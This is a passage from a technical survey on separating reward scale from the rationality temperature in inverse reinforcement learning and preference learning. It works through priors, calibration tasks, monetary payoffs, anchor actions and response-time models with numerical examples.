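In the simplest case, the opponent has only one action, so there is nothing to average over. Suppose the player has three actions with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and takes them 1.3%, 26.5% and 72.1% of the time. The unrounded frequencies give log-odds of 3 and 4 for the second and third actions against the first. X is then the identity matrix, and y is (3, 4).

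Ordinary least squares computes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is (3, 4) here. This estimates θ/τ, the weights divided by the temperature, and no later step uses the data. To separate θ from τ, Virk and colleagues assume that θ has a known length C, which they set to 1. The estimate has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so τ = 1/5 = 0.2 and θ = 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8).

They prove that this gives a unique answer exactly when two conditions hold. The rank condition requires the columns of X to be linearly independent, so that the record separates the effects of the features. If the three actions had features (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the log-odds would be 7 and 14, and any two numbers adding up to 7 would fit. The estimate (3, 4) would give τ = 0.2, while (7, 0) would give τ = 0.14. Uncertainty about the direction of the reward therefore makes the temperature uncertain too, even though the length of θ is known.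 This effect depends on the convention, since requiring the weights to sum to one would give τ = 1/7 for every solution in this example. When the rank condition fails, Virk and colleagues report all pairs of θ and τ in which θ has the right length and the equations nearly hold. To guarantee that this set contains the true pair, they must also assume an upper limit on the temperature.

The non-uniformity condition requires that the players do not choose completely at random. If they did, y would be zero, and with independent columns the only solution would be θ = 0, which does not have length one. The convention therefore cannot represent an indifferent player. As choices approach an even split, the estimated temperature rises without limit, although the players might be careful and have nothing at stake.

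With both conditions met, the errors in θ and τ shrink in proportion to 1/√N. This rate also requires every action to have some minimum probability, because the method takes logarithms of frequencies, which are unstable for rare actions. The guarantee weakens as the rarest action becomes rarer and as the features become harder to tell apart. In simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true τ of 2, the fitted exponents on N were −0.49 for θ and −0.48 for τ, compared with the theoretical −0.5.

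In small samples, the estimated temperature should tend to be too low. Random errors make the least-squares estimate of θ/τ longer on average, because its expected squared length is the true squared length plus the sum of the coordinates' variances. Suppose the true θ/τ is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and each coordinate has a standard error of 0.3. The root-mean-square length of the estimate is then 0.66, which implies a τ of about 1.5 when the true value is 2. More features make the bias worse, so an overfitted reward can make a demonstrator look more rational than they are.

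Virk and colleagues also compared their method with a standard one that takes the temperature as given, using 10,000 samples and 50 trials. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true weights:

| Method | Temperature used | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of θ set to 1 | estimated | 0.124 |
| Temperature fixed | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Temperature fixed | 1 | 0.503 |
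| Temperature fixed | 4 | 1.045 |

Nearly all of the extra error, which they present as evidence that the temperature needs to be estimated, is a change of scale. Assuming a temperature of 1 halves the length of the weights, and assuming 4 doubles it. Since the true length is 1, these changes alone produce errors of 0.5 and 1.0. The joint method avoided this error because it was given the correct length, just as the best fixed-temperature version was given the correct temperature. With an assumed length of 2, the joint method would also have made an error of about 1.0.

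In a further experiment, with a true length of 5 and a true τ of 2, the researchers ran the method with assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the correct one. The estimated temperature changed in proportion to the assumed length, while the direction of the weights stayed accurate. The assumed length could not affect the direction, because the method finds the direction before it uses C. A user who assumed a length of 1 would report a τ of 0.4, with a narrow error bar given enough data.

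Virk and colleagues hid one of the five features from the estimator and found that errors in direction and in predicted behaviour still fell as data accumulated. They do not report the temperature for this test. If the five true weights were equal, the vector of the remaining four would have length 0.89, and rescaling it to length 1 would raise the estimated τ by 12%. Choices caused by the hidden feature could also look like noise, which would raise the estimate further.

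For games with several states, the researchers assume that the weights of the long-run action values have a known length, then subtract the discounted value of the next state to recover the rewards. In simulations with eight states, the error in the rewards again fell at close to the expected rate, even when they estimated the transition probabilities from the same data. The assumption is harder to justify here. An analyst might know roughly how much money is at stake on each move, but the length of the value weights also depends on the discount factor, the dynamics and the entropy bonus, which itself contains the unknown τ.

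### Weights that sum to one

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer reward weights that sum to one because they use them directly as coefficients for averaging model parameters. They want to adapt a text generator to a user who compares pairs of outputs. They have a library of models, each trained on a different measure of quality, and they average the parameters of these models to build a personal model for the user.

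For each comparison, let d be the list of differences in score between the two outputs. The log-odds of preferring the first output are w · d/τ, which depends only on the ratio b = w/τ. If the weights sum to one, the entries of b sum to 1/τ, and so

τ = 1/Σ b_k and w = b/Σ b_k

where b_k is the kth entry. With b = (3, 4), τ is 1/7 and the weights are 3/7 and 4/7. The comparisons must also vary in enough directions to determine b in the first place, as in the rank condition for games.

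Shen and colleagues explain why they could not also set τ to one. They divide each list of differences by its largest entry, which keeps w · d between −1 and 1. With τ = 1, the model could not assign a preference a probability above 73% or below 27%, however clear the difference. Freeing τ removes that limit. The division also discards the size of the differences, so a pair of outputs that differ slightly on every measure gets the same predicted probability as a pair that differ greatly in the same proportions. If users are more consistent about large differences, the fitted τ will average over the two cases and change with the mix of easy and hard pairs in the questionnaire.

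The temperature matters little in this application because the personal model uses only the weights. To claim that one user was more careful than another, an analyst would have to defend the assumption that both users care the same amount in total.

### What a prior contributes

A prior can separate reward scale from temperature without a fixed convention. The resulting estimates look less certain because they have error bars, but the demonstrator's choices influence the split no more than they do with a fixed convention.

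Let the observer have independent normal priors, centred on zero, for the logarithm of the reward's size and the logarithm of β. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the observer is less sure about the reward than about β. A very large record of choices then shows that the product is 4, which means that the two logarithms add up to log 4, or 1.39. The priors expected a sum of zero, and Bayes' rule assigns the surprise in proportion to the prior variances, 1 and 0.25. The log reward size takes 80% of it and log β takes 20%:

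posterior mean of log reward size = 1.39 × 1/1.25 = 1.11

posterior mean of log β = 1.39 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.28

These correspond to a reward size of 3.0 and a β of 1.3. An observer with the two standard deviations swapped would get a reward size of 1.3 and a β of 3.0 from the same record, and both observers would predict the same behaviour.

The remaining standard deviation of each logarithm is √(1 × 0.25/1.25) = 0.45. The two are perfectly negatively correlated, since a larger reward must go with a smaller β. More data does not reduce this spread:

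| Standard error of the log product from the data | Posterior sd of log product | Posterior sd of log reward size | Posterior sd of log β |
|---|---|---|---|
| no data | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The fourth row uses about a hundred times as much data as the third, but the 95% interval for β stays at roughly 0.55 to 3.2. In general, once the product is known, the posterior for β is the prior for β conditional on that product.

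A plot of the posterior against the prior would still suggest learning about β, because the mean of log β moved from 0 to 0.28 and its standard deviation fell from 0.50 to 0.45. Both changes are real inferences given the prior, but they come from the data about the product and would vanish if the observer had allowed the reward's size to vary without limit. Refitting with a different prior is a better test. If the estimate of β changes and the predicted choices don't, the prior is determining β.

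Shen and colleagues fix the reward scale by convention, requiring the weights to sum to one, and also place a prior on τ. Because the scale is fixed, this prior matters less as informative comparisons accumulate, though it can matter a lot when there are few. They give log τ a normal prior with mean log 2 and standard deviation 1. At τ = 2, a user with the strongest possible preference chooses the preferred option only 62% of the time, so the prior is centred on a rather inconsistent user. For the weights they use a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for positive numbers that sum to one, which here favours no measure of quality over another.

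Their simulations show how much of the result can come from the prior. Intervals meant to contain the true value of w/τ 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals drawn from the prior alone had similar coverage and widths, because the simulated users were drawn from that same prior, so the coverage doesn't show that the weights were learned from the comparisons. Their largest library has 29 measures of quality, and ten comparisons can bear directly on at most ten of the 28 directions in which the weights can vary. In the other directions, the posterior differs from the prior only if the prior links them to directions the comparisons bear on.

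A prior can also stabilise estimates without producing outputs that users prefer. Shen and colleagues found that their Bayesian coefficients varied less between small samples of feedback than maximum-likelihood coefficients from the same choice model without the priors. But after 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the Bayesian outputs in only 28% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 45% for image captions and 43% for stories.

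### A grid of rewards and temperatures

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, were early to estimate both reward and temperature for individual demonstrators. They wanted a robot to recognise both what a novice was trying to do and that the person was a novice. They used the maximum-causal-entropy policy and interpreted a low temperature as expertise.

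Their simpler method starts with a finite list of weight vectors and a finite list of temperatures, and gives every pair an equal probability. After each demonstration ξ, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that such a person would have produced ξ, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new probability of (w, τ) = P(ξ | w, τ) × old probability / total over all pairs

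P(ξ | w, τ) is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in the demonstration ξ. The method solves for the soft values once for each (w, τ) pair and can reuse them for every later demonstration. The reported estimates are averages over all pairs, weighted by each pair's final probability.

The simulated task was to steer a robot through a grid with roads, slow zones, busy areas and places to avoid. It used five weights and six temperatures from 0.01 to 10. In each run the list contained between 5 and 20 weight vectors, including the true one. Five demonstrations were usually enough to classify the person's expertise correctly as low, medium or high, and about fifteen gave good estimates of the weights. After 20 demonstrations the method still could not distinguish temperatures of 5 and 10, because behaviour at both is close to random. More demonstrations, up to 40, improved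 the estimates.

The researchers also fixed either the weights or the temperature at a deliberately wrong value, and the joint method did far better. This was an easy comparison, since its list contained the truth and the restricted lists did not. When they removed the true values from the joint method's list as well, its average error in temperature tripled and its regret was about six times as large. (Regret here is the average gap between the soft values under the true and estimated weights, relative to the largest true value.)

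Carreno-Medrano and colleagues could separate reward from temperature because they divided every weight vector on the list by the sum of its entries, so that no vector was a multiple of another. Listing a finite number of temperatures would not have been enough, though it could have appeared to be. In a later test with real users, the temperatures were 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and the weights before normalisation were 0, 0.5 or 1. If the list had kept both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the second vector would have needed exactly twice the temperature of the first to predict the same behaviour. Because no temperature on the list is twice another, these two vectors would never have tied exactly, and with enough data the method would have settled on one pair of reward and temperature only because the equivalent pair was not on the list.

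Their second method searches a continuous range of values with a Markov chain, an algorithm that takes random steps and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each weight has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the temperature has a normal prior with mean 5.005 and standard deviation 1.5, restricted to values between 0.01 and 10. The method was compared with a grid of 20 weight vectors that left out the true weights, in 100 simulated cases with true temperatures up to 5. The grid's average error in temperature was about 1.5 times as large as the Markov chain's, and its regret was about 2.5 times as large. The grid was four times faster, however, and recovered the direction of the weights almost as well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the Markov chain, where 1 is perfect.

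The bounds on the weights do not identify the scale in this version. A person with five equal weights of 0.2 and a temperature of 1 behaves exactly like one with five weights of 1 and a temperature of 5. Both fit within the bounds, and the prior density on temperature is about 35 times higher for the second. The uniform prior on the weights also favours higher temperatures, because a wider range of weights is then consistent with a given estimate of w/τ. With d weights, this multiplies the posterior density of τ by τ^d, up to the highest temperature the bounds allow. Even with unlimited data from the person whose temperature is 1, the posterior mean of τ would be about 4.4.

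Other parts of the model may have prevented this. The printed optimisation problem also caps the sum of the weights, and a cap of 1 would exclude the second explanation, but the printed sampling algorithm does not apply the cap. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also mention a bonus for reaching the target. The reward formula has no separate term for it, but a bonus of fixed size would set the scale. Their regret measure combines the estimated weights with the true temperature, so it would penalise a badly wrong scale. The continuous method did well on this measure, so something other than the bounds probably set the scale.

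### Six drivers of a simulated robot

The test with real users used the grid again. Six people each drew roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse, then steered a robot through it once. The grid combined 19 weight vectors, covering path length, restricted areas and preferred roads, with five temperatures, for a total of 95 pairs. Because each person made only one run, the researchers updated the probabilities after every action.

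| User | Estimated τ | Weights (path, restricted areas, roads) | Steps taken | Wrong-way steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 0.64, 0.36, 0.00 | 148 | 3 |
| 02 | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 130 | 15 |
| 05 | 0.99 | 0.66, 0.00, 0.34 | 168 | 36 |
| 06 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 162 | 23 |
| 07 | 0.87 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 | 132 | 15 |
| 08 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.00, 0.33 | 176 | 40 |

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues conclude that users 01, 02 and 06 were more expert than the others. They say that only the relative order of the temperatures matters here, but that order can also depend on the convention, as the example of the two commuters showed. The two groups do remain distinct when the weights are rescaled to length one, with temperatures of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the first group and 1.2 to 1.3 for the second. The alternative explanation also remains possible, however. Dividing the weights by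 the temperatures shows that user 02 responded about twice as strongly to path length as user 08 did, and user 08 may have been a competent driver who cared little about how long a simulated robot took.

To check the weights, the researchers generated near-perfect routes from them. The route for user 08 took 110 steps instead of 176 and never went the wrong way along a road. This suggests the inferred priorities were sensible, although nobody asked the users about their priorities. The check does not test the estimated temperatures, because the researchers replaced them all with 0.001 to generate the routes.

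User 07 drove almost as well as user 02 by the counts in the table but has nearly three times the estimated temperature. The posterior for user 07 had two peaks, one corresponding to a fairly expert driver who ignored the preferred roads and the other to a less expert driver who ignored the restricted areas. The reported averages match a probability of about 18% for weights of (0.67, 0.33, 0) with τ = 0.3, and 82% for weights of (0.67, 0, 0.33) with τ = 1. Unlike the ambiguity about scale, this one is between explanations that predict different behaviour, so further runs by the same person could resolve it.

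### Averaging over β, and fitting by turns

The case of user 07 shows why it can help to marginalise over β, which means adding up the posterior probability of each reward over all values of β. An observer who fixed τ at 0.3 would have concluded that this person cared about restricted areas and not about roads, but would have concluded the opposite with τ fixed at 1. Marginalising keeps both possibilities, weighted by their posterior probability. The average reward can still be misleading, because its weights (0.67, 0.06, 0.27) describe neither of the two possible drivers.

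Marginalising does not remove the ambiguity about scale. In the example with normal priors, the marginal distribution of the log reward size still has a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.45, both of which come partly from the prior on β. Marginalising can also lead to an error if someone later multiplies the separate estimates. The posterior means are 3.35 for the reward size and 1.46 for β, and their product is 4.9, although the data determine that the product of the two quantities is 4. The product of the means is too high because the two quantities are negatively correlated. An analyst who needs to predict choices should average the product itself or the predicted probabilities.

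A common alternative is to hold β fixed and find the best weights, then hold those weights fixed and find the best β, and repeat. If only the likelihood is used, this procedure stops after the first round. Suppose the best-fitting product of β and reward size is 4. If the search starts at β = 2, the first step gives a reward size of 2, and the second step leaves β at 2 because it is already optimal. Starting at β = 10 gives a reward size of 0.4. Both searches converge immediately to different estimates, so fast convergence is not evidence that the estimates are correct.

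With a weak prior, the estimates drift slowly along the line of equally good fits instead of stopping. In the example with normal priors, suppose the data determine the log product with a standard error of 0.1. Each full round then closes about 5% of the remaining distance to the best values, so halving that distance takes 14 rounds. With a standard error of 0.01, it takes almost 1,400. More data slows the drift because the likelihood falls more steeply away from the line, which makes each step shorter. The likelihood hardly changes during the drift, so a program that stops when the likelihood levels off will report a β close to its starting value.

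A penalty on large weights, which programmers often add to prevent overfitting, can make the drift endless. Halving the weights and doubling β leaves the fit unchanged but reduces the penalty, so if nothing limits β, there is no best solution. The weights shrink towards zero and β grows for as long as the program runs. Estimating the product first and dividing it afterwards, as the least-squares method for games does, avoids both problems and shows exactly where the assumption is used.

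## Calibration tasks, known payoffs and response times

A convention or a prior splits the product of β and reward into two factors without evidence of their true values. An observer can get this evidence in three ways: give the person a task whose reward is already known, include a payoff in known units among their options, or time their decisions. Each method needs its own assumptions about the person, and the observer can test only some of them.

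### Fitting β to a known reward

In a calibration task, the observer tells the person what to aim for, such as points for correct answers, and records their choices. The reward R is known, so β is the only unknown. If c_i is the option chosen on occasion i, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(β) = Σ [βR(c_i) − log Σ exp(βR(c))]

where the outer sum runs over occasions and the inner one over the options available. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to β is the average reward that the model expects. Setting the slope to zero therefore gives

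Σ R(c_i) = Σ (expected reward under the model at β)

The best-fitting β makes the model's expected reward equal to the reward the person earned. Expected reward rises with β, so only one value can satisfy this condition. Suppose someone chooses 100 times between £2 and £1 and takes the £2 on 80 occasions, earning £1.80 on average. The model's expected reward is £1 plus the probability of choosing £2, so that probability must be 0.8, which makes β log 4, or 1.39 per pound. The standard error is 0.25 and shrinks with more choices. If the person took the £2 every time, the data would again give only a lower bound on β.

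Very easy and very hard questions reveal little about β. If the payoffs of two options differ by d, a choice between them carries information d²p(1 − p) about β, where p is the probability of picking the better one. This is greatest when βd is about 2.4 and the person picks the better option 92% of the time. A hundred such choices estimate β with a standard error of 15%. A question that the person gets right 52.5% of the time carries about 176 times less information, and one they get right 99.75% of the time carries five times less. Since the observer doesn't know β in advance, it makes sense to use a range of payoff differences.

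If actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, the same condition applies to sequences of decisions under the maximum-causal-entropy policy, with total reward in place of the reward for one choice. In the earlier two-step example, the demonstrator can stop for a reward of 1, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. With β = 1 they earn 0.845 on average, and no other β predicts that average. When outcomes are random, the condition uses the expected values of the demonstrator's actions, so a lucky outcome isn't counted as skill.

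The observer then reuses the fitted β on the task whose reward is unknown. If calibration gives β = 1.5 per point, and the observer infers from behaviour on the new task that β times the reward is 3, the reward is worth 2 points.

This assumes first that the person values each assigned point as one unit of whatever they care about. Suppose their β is 1 per unit, but a point is worth only half a unit to them. Calibration then gives a β of 0.5 per point. If the product of β and reward on the new task is 2, the observer reports a reward of 4, though it is worth 2 units to the person. The reward is still 4 points, and this figure misleads only when the observer compares it with the answer for someone who values points more.

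The errors are worse if the person adopts the assigned goal but keeps some goals of their own. Suppose the better option pays one point more but takes effort they would give up half a point to avoid. With a β of 2, they choose it 73% of the time. The observer, who doesn't know about the effort, mistakes their reluctance for error and fits a β of 1.

The second assumption is that β carries over between tasks. If someone's β is 2 in a quiz and 1 when they steer a robot arm, an observer who reuses the quiz value will report half the true reward. Jeon and colleagues allow separate coefficients for different kinds of feedback, and if β measures skill, each coefficient needs its own calibration. If the noise comes from reasons the observer can't see, a task with an assigned reward removes many of those reasons, and the calibrated β will be too high for ordinary choices. Ghosal and colleagues calibrate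 people this way in experiments described later.

A second calibration with different stakes partly checks whether β is constant. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time when it is worth one point more should pick it 88% of the time when it is worth two points more. If they pick it only 80% of the time, the second test gives β = 0.69 instead of 1, and a single β doesn't fit even the calibration task. A consistent β would be encouraging, but it wouldn't establish that the same value holds where the reward is unknown.

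*Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model* (Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2019) studies a program that repeatedly offers a user a shortlist and learns from what they pick. It gives each option a positive score v and assumes that the user picks options in proportion to their scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant does not change the choice probabilities, so the paper sets the largest score to 1. If v = exp(βR), this multiplication adds the same amount to every reward and leaves β unchanged. Researchers sometimes cite work on preselection bandits for the claim that β is impossible to estimate without a calibration reward, but that claim concerns a different ambiguity.

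The 2020 version is more relevant because the proofs in the *Supplementary material to "Preselection Bandits"* allow "some arbitrary degree of preciseness", γ. If γ is an exponent on the scores, as the algebra there suggests, it has the same role as β. Scores of 1 and 0.5 with an exponent of 2 give an 80% chance of picking the better option, and so do scores of 1 and 0.25 with an exponent of 1. The largest score is 1 in both cases, so the normalisation doesn't distinguish them. This doesn't show that calibration is the only remedy.

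### Payoffs in known units

When the choices being explained involve money, the observer can use it to set the reward scale, so β doesn't have to carry over from another task. Suppose people choose between train tickets that differ in price and comfort, and the fitted coefficients are 0.5 per dollar saved and 1.0 for a comfortable seat. Each coefficient is β times a reward weight. If the observer measures reward in dollars, the weight on a dollar saved is 1 by definition, so β is 0.5 per dollar and the temperature is 2 dollars. A comfortable seat is worth 1.0/0.5, or 2 dollars.

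At a temperature of 2 dollars, the person chooses the better of two tickets 73% of the time when it is better by 2 dollars, counting both price and comfort, and 88% of the time when it is better by 4 dollars. If the observer had recorded prices in cents, the temperature would be 200 cents and these percentages would be the same.

The temperature estimate is only as accurate as the money coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, which gives a temperature between 1.4 and 3.3 dollars. If people barely respond to price, the data hardly constrain the temperature. The coefficient can also be biased. For example, if more expensive trains are quieter in ways the observer hasn't recorded, people will seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimates of both the temperature and the value of comfort will be too high.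 The observer also assumes that each dollar matters equally, which is reasonable for train tickets but not for a choice between keeping a small sum and risking a house.

Comparisons between people are harder because a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone. Suppose a second passenger has coefficients of 0.25 per dollar and 1.0 for comfort, which give a temperature of $4 and a value of $4 for comfort. This passenger may be less careful and like comfort more, or both passengers may be equally careful and like comfort equally, but the second is richer and a dollar matters half as much. The passengers' choices fit both explanations. Money gives a definite exchange rate between reward and noise for one person, but it can't show how much two people care in any common unit of wellbeing.

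### Anchor actions

Economists often fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. The anchor is typically staying at home or not buying anything, and its reward is usually set to zero. *Identification and Anchors*, part of the documentation for econirl, a software package that fits these models, proves what an anchor achieves when the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

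Call the anchor a₀ and its reward r₀(s). In the maximum-causal-entropy policy, the differences between the soft values of actions equal τ times the differences between their log-probabilities. The policy therefore reveals how much better or worse each action is than the anchor, in units of τ. Writing the soft value of the state in terms of the anchor gives

V(s) = r₀(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a₀) V(s′) − τ log π(a₀|s)

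This equation has only one solution when γ is below 1. The observer can use V to calculate the soft value of the anchor, then of every other action, and then the rewards. The anchor thus removes the ambiguity from potential shaping.

The proof in the documentation fixes τ at 1. If τ is unknown and the anchor's reward is zero, doubling τ doubles V and every recovered reward. The anchor's reward stays at zero, so it is consistent with any scale.

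A known nonzero reward doesn't determine the scale either if the other rewards are unrestricted. In the two-step example, the demonstrator continues with probability 0.578 and then takes the better option with probability 0.731. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is 1 for stopping and 0 for the worse final option. The log-odds of choosing the better option are 1, so its reward is τ. The probability of continuing then implies an immediate reward of 1 − τ for continuing. Each τ yields a consistent set of rewards, and these sets are no longer multiples of each other. To determine the scale, the observer needs another known reward in addition to one per state. If the immediate reward for continuing is known to be 0, then 1 − τ = 0 and τ is 1.

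According to the documentation, a wrong anchor still reproduces the observed behaviour but can mislead when circumstances change. In the example with τ = 1, suppose the observer wrongly believes that the worse final option has a reward of 1. The recovered rewards are then 2 for the better final option and −1 for continuing. Now suppose a new rule gives people who continue only a 50% chance of reaching the final choice, and nothing otherwise. Under the true rewards, 42% of people would continue, but the recovered rewards predict 30%.

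### How response times separate strength of preference from caution

Two people who choose equally well may take very different times to do so. Psychologists often explain both the choice and the time with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence at time t is

E(t) = ut + B(t)

where the drift u is the difference in reward between options A and B, and B(t) is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 each second. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. Distant barriers mean a cautious person.

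The probability of each choice follows from a quantity that stays constant on average. Over any interval of length h, the noise multiplies the average of exp(−2uE) by exp(2u²h), and the drift multiplies it by exp(−2u²h). The two effects cancel, so the average stays at its starting value of 1. When the person decides, E is either a or −a. If p is the probability of choosing A, then

p exp(−2au) + (1 − p) exp(2au) = 1

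and solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2au))

This is the usual rule for pairwise comparison, with β = 2a. The rationality coefficient in this model therefore measures caution, and choices identify only the product of caution and reward.

The mean decision time follows from the fact that the noise averages zero. The average evidence at the moment of decision is therefore u times the average time. It is also ap − a(1 − p), which equals a tanh(au), so

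mean decision time = (a/u) tanh(au)

or a² when u is zero. The time depends on the ratio of a to u as well as on their product, and this breaks the tie:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward, u | 1 | 0.5 |
| Barrier, a | 1 | 2 |
| Product, au | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the better option | 88% | 88% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 seconds | 3.05 seconds |

We can recover u by coding a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then tanh(au), and dividing it by the mean response time gives u/a. For Person 2, this is 0.76/3.05, or 0.25. Person 2 chooses A 88% of the time, which implies that au = 1. Multiplying u/a by au gives u² = 0.25, so u = 0.5. Person 2 has less at stake but waits for more evidence.

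With several pairs of options, the observer can test whether one barrier fits them all. For any pair with unequal rewards, the log-odds of the choice multiplied by the mean decision time and divided by the average choice should equal 2a². For Person 2, this is 2 × 3.05/0.76, or about 8. If this value differs between hard and easy pairs, the person may be changing their barrier with the difficulty of the pair.

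### The unit of noise

This result doesn't fully separate reward from noise, because the model fixes the noise level at 1. Suppose the evidence is instead ut + sB(t), where s is the noise level. Multiplying u, a and s by the same positive number scales the evidence and the barriers equally, so choices and response times don't change. Together, choices and times therefore identify only u/s and a/s. Setting s to 1 is a normalisation, much like setting β to 1.

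Response times can therefore distinguish haste from weak preference, as long as the noise level is the same. If inattention changes the noise level, they can mislead an observer. Suppose Person 1 becomes distracted and s rises to 2, with the same reward and barrier. The person now picks the better option 62% of the time and takes 0.24 seconds on average. An observer who assumes that s is 1 would estimate u and a at 0.5 each, and wrongly conclude that the person cares half as much as before and has become less cautious. The same problem arises if the drift is a multiple of the difference in reward and the multiple varies from person to person.

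The observer also has to subtract time not spent deciding, such as time spent reading the question and pressing a key. If this takes half a second and the observer ignores it, Person 1's mean decision time appears to be 1.26 seconds. The estimates become u = 0.78 and a = 1.29, so someone who reads slowly appears cautious and rather indifferent.

### What times reveal without a model of the noise

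The drift-diffusion model makes strong assumptions, and economists have asked how much can be inferred from response times without them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, start from the problem that even the direction of an inferred preference depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose that option x beats y by 1 unit on 70% of occasions and loses to it by 4 units on the other 30%. The person picks x most of the time, so an observer who assumes symmetric noise concludes that they prefer x, although y is better on average by half a unit.

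Their method requires only that people decide faster when the difference they perceive at that moment is larger. In the example, the choices of y would then be quick. If the observed choices of y are slow, the example can't be the explanation. Let p be the share of choices of x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the proportions of x and y choices made within time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y if, for every t,

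F_y(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) F_x(t)

After multiplying both sides by 1 − p, the condition is that, within any given time, x must have been chosen at least as often as y. They also show that two large families of models, drift diffusion and random utility with symmetric noise, always produce data that meet this condition. An observer who trusts one of those models can therefore use the weaker assumptions and still draw every conclusion about direction that the model would support.

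If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that the person never compared directly. Suppose someone prefers z to x by an average of m and picks z with probability p. By symmetry, the perceived difference exceeds 2m as often as it falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − p. The choices made when it exceeds 2m are the fastest choices of z and make up a fraction (1 − p)/p of them, so the time at that percentile corresponds to a difference of 2m. This is the 67th percentile if the person picks z over x 60% of the time, and the 25th if they pick z over y 80% of the time. If the 67th-percentile time against x is 3 seconds and the 25th-percentile time against y is 2 seconds, then z beats x by less than it beats y, so x is better than y. Comparing mean times wouldn't justify this conclusion.

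If the observer also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, they can predict exactly how often the person would pick x over y. The method protects against a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise, but none of these results determines the absolute levels of reward and noise. The observer doesn't know how a perceived difference translates into a response time, so the choices and times would be the same if every reward and all the noise were doubled and each time corresponded to twice the difference.

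### Learning faster and identifying the scale

Machine-learning researchers have mainly used response times to learn preferences from fewer questions. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Because the choices hardly vary, they show little about how much a customer dislikes each product, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

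The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ, and regresses the ratio of average choice to average decision time on those features. This estimates θ/a, where a is the unknown barrier. The aim is to find the customer's favourite option, which stays the same when all the weights are divided by a. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times reduced the rate of wrong answers. The benefit came from questions with strong preferences. Response times added little when preferences were weak, but did no harm.

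Choices alone are usually used to estimate 2aθ. The researchers treat this estimate and the one from the ratio as alternatives, since either will rank the options, but together they would also determine the scale. For Person 2, choices give 2au = 2 and the ratio gives u/a = 0.25. Multiplying them gives 2u² = 0.5, so u is 0.5. Dividing 2au by u/a gives 2a² = 8, so a is 2.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt the idea to large collections of comparisons in which each pair may appear only once. There is then no average time for a pair, and a statistical model has to predict it. Errors in the predicted time would normally feed straight into the reward. Their loss function adds a correction, the gap between actual and predicted time multiplied by a rough first estimate of the reward, so that small errors in the auxiliary estimates have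 almost no effect on the final one. They fix the barrier at 1 in the main analysis. Applied to one pair of options, their formulas for the variance of the estimates give these comparisons:

| Difference in reward | Picks the better option | Choices needed without times, for each one needed with times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 34 |

The advantage grows so quickly because errors become exponentially rarer as the difference in reward rises, while the mean response time falls only in proportion. This advantage is a gain in precision within a model whose scale is already fixed. Sawarni and colleagues show that when a is unknown, the method learns the reward divided by a, with the same guarantees.

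*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only examples of someone's binary choices can't adapt to every new reward function, and argues that adding response times removes this limitation. It also fixes the barriers, at 1/2 and −1/2, which is equivalent to the convention β = 1 because β = 2a. If two groups of people differed in caution, the model would therefore attribute the difference to their rewards.

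In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) test a time-based estimator on human decisions. The estimator fits a function x of the options by minimising tx²/2 − zx, where t is the response time and z is 1 or −1 depending on the choice. The minimum is at x = z/t for a single observation, and at the average z divided by the average t over many observations. The method needs no particular distribution of times as long as the fitted family of functions includes this ratio. The framework includes the drift-diffusion model as a special case and also covers race models, which allow more than two options.

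Echenique and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices per person between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, then predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions compared with using choices alone. It also raised the estimated discount factors, so people appeared more patient. A discount factor affects the relative value of options, so response times changed more than the estimated overall scale. If the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, estimates with and without response times would converge on the same discount factor given enough data. The difference must therefore come from the limited number of choices or from some error in the model. Echenique and colleagues trust the estimates that use response times because they predict better, which is a fair reason but doesn't show which explanation is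 correct.

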